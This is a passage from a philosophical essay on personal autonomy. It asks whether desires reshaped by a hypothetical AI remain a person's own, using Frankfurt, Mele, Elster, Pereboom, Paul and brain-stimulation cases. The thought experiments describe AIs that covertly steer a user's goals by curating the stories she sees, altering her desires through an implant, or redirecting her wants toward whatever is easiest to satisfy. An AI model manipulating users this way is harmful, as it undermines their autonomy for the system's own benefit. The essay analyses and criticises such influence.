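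An *arranging* AI never raises the subject. It finds her interesting problems to solve at the pharmacy, fills her evenings with pleasant activities, and keeps showing her true stories about junior doctors who regret their choice.

A *stimulating* AI works through an implant far more precise than any that exists today. It makes her less excited when she thinks about medicine and makes her current job feel more rewarding.

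### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) is about what people think of their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire about your own desires. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* retells his example of a psychologist who treats addicts. She might want to feel a craving, to understand her patients better, without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt was mainly interested in a stronger attitude, the second-order volition, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on.

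Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but doesn't want to act on the craving. When he does, he acts against his will. A willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. He couldn't stop if he tried, but Frankfurt held that by endorsing the desire "he has made his will his own", as MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the paper quote him. Frankfurt later added that the endorsement must be wholehearted.

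On this account, Helen's contentment is her own if she wants it to guide her. If she looks back on the year and is relieved that she gave up a plan that was making her restless, her desire to stay is her own, whichever AI produced it. That conclusion seems right for the AI that used arguments, but doubtful for the other two.

The account gives grounds to condemn the stimulating AI only if the AI does a poor job. If the implant removed her excitement about medicine but left her convinced that she ought to become a doctor, she would be dismayed at how little she now cared, much like the unwilling addict. But an AI that could change the desire could probably also change her opinion of it, and the account would then count the new desire as her own. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a hypothetical patient who embraces her new desires during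 stimulation and is horrified by them once it stops, a reaction she would never have if the stimulation were permanent.

Adding further levels doesn't help, because the AI could also have changed whether Helen endorses her endorsement. Critics have long complained that this kind of checking never ends. The problem also arises without technology. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who wears what her husband likes, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as unimportant. She seems to endorse all this wholeheartedly, so by Frankfurt's standard her deference is her own.

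Frankfurt accepted this consequence. In a 2002 reply to critics, he wrote that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that the person would then be responsible for what they did with it, because circumstances outside our control form us all. This view defends the analogy without qualification and is consistent, but it gives Helen no protection from a sufficiently skilful AI.

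### The history of the desire

Other philosophers look at how the desire came about. John Christman proposed in "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) that a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have if they had paid attention. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may interfere with their ability to reflect.

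The arguing AI does well by this standard, because Helen followed the whole process and could have objected at any point. The arranging AI probably fails, because she would have been furious if she had noticed in March that it was choosing stories to put her off medicine. The stimulating AI fails for the same reason, unless she asked for the stimulation.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele uses two imaginary philosophers, Ann and Beth, to show why it matters how people acquire their values. Ann's devotion to her work grew over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so her dean, who wants more publications, has her secretly brainwashed until her values match Ann's. Both women now endorse their devotion equally, but Mele thinks only Ann's is autonomous. Roughly, Beth's new values aren't her own because the brainwashing bypassed her capacity to control her mental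 life, she can't in practice get rid of them, and she didn't arrange the brainwashing herself.

Mele's conditions clearly imply that a goal changed by the stimulating AI is not the person's own if the effect is hard to undo. They also explain why paying a hypnotist to remove a craving for cigarettes is different, since the smoker arranged it. The arranging AI is harder to classify because Helen read every story and used her own judgement on each one, but never got to judge the selection.

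Christman's version has a weakness similar to Frankfurt's, because it depends on what Helen would object to, and an AI could change that too. If the AI first made her comfortable with being steered, she could learn the whole history of her contentment and not mind. Christman's requirement that nothing interfere with her reflection should rule this out, but somebody would have to decide which influences had interfered, and by then Helen would be a poor judge.

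Judging desires by their history can also protect harmful ones. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, imagine Betty, a woman with severe anorexia whose brain stimulator helps her to eat. She wants to stop the treatment because she regards anorexia as part of who she is, and her parents consider secretly taking control of the device. If they did, and she came to endorse her new desire to eat, Frankfurt's account would treat that desire as hers. An account like Christman's might not, because she could object to how she acquired it. The same account might even treat her refusal to eat as autonomous, if she embraced how she had come to it.

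Mele's version is harder for an AI to get around, because whether a process bypassed Helen's judgement is a fact about the past that no later change in her opinions can alter. But she can't find this out by introspection, since Beth's devotion to philosophy feels just like Ann's. She would need records of what the AI did, or someone who saw it happen.

### Wanting only what is available

Jon Elster was suspicious of desires that match what a person can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he used the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and so stops wanting them. He called this adaptive preference formation. The fox's desire changes unconsciously, to spare it the discomfort of wanting what it can't have. Elster distinguished this from learning that the grapes are sour and from deliberately training oneself to want less.

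Elster's idea would count against one version of the arranging AI. If it failed to mention the deadline for medical school, and Helen gradually decided that she had never much wanted to go, her contentment would be like the fox's. The arguing AI might tell her how long the training takes, which would be ordinary learning. But the stimulating AI could change her while leaving every option open, and Elster's idea gives no reason to object to that. The idea would also rarely apply in the age of abundance that Musk expects. People who can have almost anything have little reason to talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have, but an AI could still redirect their wants towards whatever was easiest to provide.

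Elster's idea can also cover too much. Someone who can't have children may slowly come to love a life without them, and it would be insulting to tell them that this love isn't really theirs. Feminist philosophers disagree over harder examples, such as women who stay with violent husbands. Martha Nussbaum described Vasanti, a woman in India who saw her husband's abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot. Marilyn Friedman argues that a woman's choice to stay could be autonomous if she had thought critically about her other options. A preference that fits the available options therefore needs a closer look, especially if the AI chose those options, but the fit alone doesn't show that the preference isn't the person's own.

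### Pereboom's four cases

All these accounts assume that there is a real difference between manipulation and an ordinary upbringing. Derk Pereboom questioned this in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), where a Professor Plum murders a Ms White for his own advantage. In every version Plum wants to be moved by his selfish desire, nothing compels him, and he could respond to reasons if they were different. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning changes:

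1. Neuroscientists control it from moment to moment by remote technology.
2. Neuroscientists programmed it into him at the start of his life and have left him alone since.
3. His family and community trained him into it when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where earlier physical causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects people to agree that Plum doesn't deserve blame when neuroscientists control him from moment to moment. He finds no difference between each case and the next that could make Plum blameworthy, so he concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the ordinary world either, and that nobody does if determinism is true.

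Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if determinism is true, have two main replies. One is that the cases differ in an important way. The difference might lie in Mele's conditions, since remote control bypasses Plum's judgement and most upbringing doesn't. The other reply, which Michael McKenna made in 2008, starts from the ordinary case, where most people think a murderer can deserve blame. If Pereboom is right that the cases don't differ in any important way, McKenna argues, then it isn't clear that Plum is blameless even when the neuroscientists control him.

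The "all goals are shaped" defence resembles McKenna's reply, applied to goals instead of blame. Its defenders point out that Helen's upbringing shaped her goals and still left them her own, and they ask how an AI's influence would be so different. But even if this defence succeeds, it does not show that she would still have the role Musk describes. Even if Plum deserves blame for the murder, the neuroscientists gave him his motive. Similarly, Helen's contentment might be hers by every standard philosophers have proposed, but if the AI produced it to have something easy to satisfy, she is no longer the source of the goal that the AI serves, which is the complaint Galbraith made about producers and their customers' wants.

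Parents also give their children goals, but because parents are human, those goals still come from human will. Musk spoke of humans in general as a source of will, and they would keep that role however much they influenced one another, but would lose it if AI systems came to produce most of the wants those systems serve.

It is less clear whether it matters that nobody intended the change. Pugh and colleagues note that on some accounts only another agent can undermine a person's autonomy, so a hacker could but a disease couldn't. Pereboom disagrees. He thinks Plum would be no more to blame if a machine that nobody had designed were controlling him. An AI trained on approval falls somewhere between a hacker and a disease. Its makers may never have wanted Helen to give up medicine, but the change was not an accident, because the training favoured whatever raised her satisfaction.

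### Changes people welcome

Education is supposed to change what people care about. A literature teacher has failed if all the pupils leave with exactly the tastes they came with. Forbidding the AI to influence Helen's goals at all would therefore rule out education, even though it would be the simplest way to keep her goals her own.

Agnes Callard describes this kind of change from the learner's side in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. She can't yet hear what is good about it, so her present values don't fully explain why she bothers. Callard thinks the student acts on a partial grasp of a value that she hopes to understand better. The student makes herself listen, notices when her attention drifts and accepts her teacher's guidance. By the time she loves the music, the new value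 is partly her own achievement.

If Helen had asked for help in becoming content with her job, the AI that chose her reading and her evenings would be much more like that teacher, because those choices would be part of what she had asked for. Even electrical stimulation might help some people govern themselves. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* argues that it is more likely to strengthen than to weaken the autonomy of people with major depression, because the illness undermines autonomy so badly. But Callard's student has to work at her new value over months and can slow down or drop the class, whereas an implant that gave her a love of music overnight would require no work from her.

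An AI could still have planted the first interest. Teachers do that too, and it would be odd to complain that a student enrolled in a music class only because someone played her a good recording. The recording is harmless because she has plenty of chances afterward to find out that she doesn't like the music.

Some changes don't allow such gradual testing. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to have a child. A person can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and the experience may change what they care about, so they can't simply estimate which life would satisfy them more. Paul also imagines a person who has the chance to become a vampire. The person's friends have all done it and say it is wonderful, but they may like it only because they are now vampires. She suggests that in such cases people should ask whether they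 want to discover the new life, whatever it turns out to be like.

An AI might remove part of the difficulty by predicting very accurately how Helen would feel after having a child or finishing medical school, but it couldn't remove all of it. A correct prediction that she would be glad afterwards has the same weakness as the vampires' advice, because the change itself produces the person who is glad. Under Paul's approach, Helen can still agree before the change to become somebody whose wants she can't foresee, but none of the three AIs asked her whether she would.

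### A patient with two states of mind

A 62-year-old Dutch patient actually faced a choice like this, as Albert Leentjens and colleagues described in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes to treat his advanced Parkinson's disease. The stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated sense of his own importance and had run up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but he could no longer leave his bed, and no setting preserved both his judgement and his mobility.

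That left a nursing home, where he would be mentally well but severely disabled, or a long-stay psychiatric ward, where he would be manic but able to move and look after himself. With the stimulation off, the doctors considered him competent to decide, and in that state he chose the stimulation and the ward. He was then admitted under a legal committal, as he wished.

Pugh and colleagues compare his choice to that of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without swimming to his death. In their view, the patient made one autonomous decision to give up his capacity for many later ones, because being able to move mattered more to him over the rest of his life. The comparison fits fairly well if the ward is the mast, since the ward let him live with his altered mind without the debts and chaos that had come with it.

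Felicitas Kraemer argued that the man's choice was less about autonomy than authenticity, which roughly means feeling like oneself. In *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Richter (2026) calls this kind of reading somewhat speculative and objects that it relies on a single patient. The objection seems fair, since the published summary gives no sign that the man felt more himself when he was manic, and he may just have hated the thought of spending the rest of his life in bed.

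His doctors followed the choice he made with stimulation off, because only then could he understand it. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle cases where a person is competent in both conditions. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D’Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Ruth, whose stimulator makes her gloomy. She understands her options equally well with it on or off, but when it is on she refuses a difficult cancer operation that might prolong her life, and when it is off she feels able to face it.

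Meier and D'Sa suggest five ways to proceed. Doctors could follow the choice she makes in her usual state, her latest choice or her earliest one. They could also record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, or look for a treatment she would accept in both. Each has drawbacks. For example, her usual state may change after the operation, and her latest choice may come from a state she has been in for only an hour. Showing her the recorded reasons would probably teach her the most, but if her choices still differed between the two states, she would have no neutral state in which to decide, because the stimulator is always either on or off.

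Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, favour judging authenticity by a person's values over time instead of at a single moment. This approach would help with Ruth if she had always been a fighter, but less with somebody who had good reason to break with their past.

Helen would be in a worse position than either patient. The Dutch patient could answer while he understood both futures, and his doctors had no obvious interest in which he picked. Ruth can switch her device off and see whether she still agrees with herself. Helen could not switch off the arranging AI's effect on her, and she would remember the year of evenings as pleasant. If an AI had been part of her mind for twenty years, she might be able to switch it off, but without it she would hardly be the same woman who had first agreed to it.

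### What sets an AI's influence apart

Four features could make an AI's influence more troubling than the influences people already live with. It might understand the person far better than the person understands it, adjust to every reaction, gain from how the person changes, and have no independent rival. Parents and advertisers share some of these:

| | Parents | Advertisers | An AI that lives with someone for years |
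|---|---|---|---|
| Far better understanding of the other party | Yes, while the child is small | Partly, though often of groups more than individuals | Possibly, and permanently |
| Continuous adjustment | Yes, while they live together | To some extent online | Yes |
| A stake in the result | Often | Yes | Yes, if training rewards approval or use |
| No independent rival | Only in the early years | No | Possibly, in a merged mind |

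Parents are the closest human comparison to a superintelligence that could influence a person's goals. A mother understands her two-year-old far better than he understands her, responds to him all day, and may badly want him to take over the family business. But most parents also want their children to think for themselves, and their advantage in understanding shrinks every year. By fifteen the boy can learn from friends, teachers and the internet that his mother is wrong, and a few years later he can move out. With a superintelligence, the gap in understanding would grow instead.

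Advertisers have a stake in what people want, but each competes with thousands of others, and with friends who criticise the product. In his reply to Galbraith, Hayek granted that producers try to shape tastes, but argued that none can determine what people want, because each is only one influence among many. His defence of learned wants therefore does little to defend those learned from a single AI that chooses most of what a person reads, hears and does.

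Today's systems don't have all four features. They predict individuals rather poorly, and people can compare one company's chatbot with another's. But continuous adjustment is already a concern with brain implants. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* reports that 57 per cent of participating researchers raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over devices that adjust the current automatically. One thought this would trouble psychiatric patients more, because people see a tremor as a fault but see their mood as part of who they are.

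An AI that understands far more than Helen need not be a threat to her, since good doctors and teachers have the same advantage and use it to help. The advantage becomes dangerous when the AI also gains from changing her, because it then has a reason to do so as well as the ability. An independent rival could point out in March that she has seen forty stories about unhappy junior doctors and none about happy ones.

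These features also complicate the comparison between the three AIs. If the arguing AI, which looked the most respectful, had all four features, it could work out which honest arguments would move Helen, present them on the evenings when she was most tired, and never face a reply as good as its own. The arranging AI could be quite harmless if Helen had asked for its help, could see what it was choosing for her, and had a friend at medical school who rang every Sunday.
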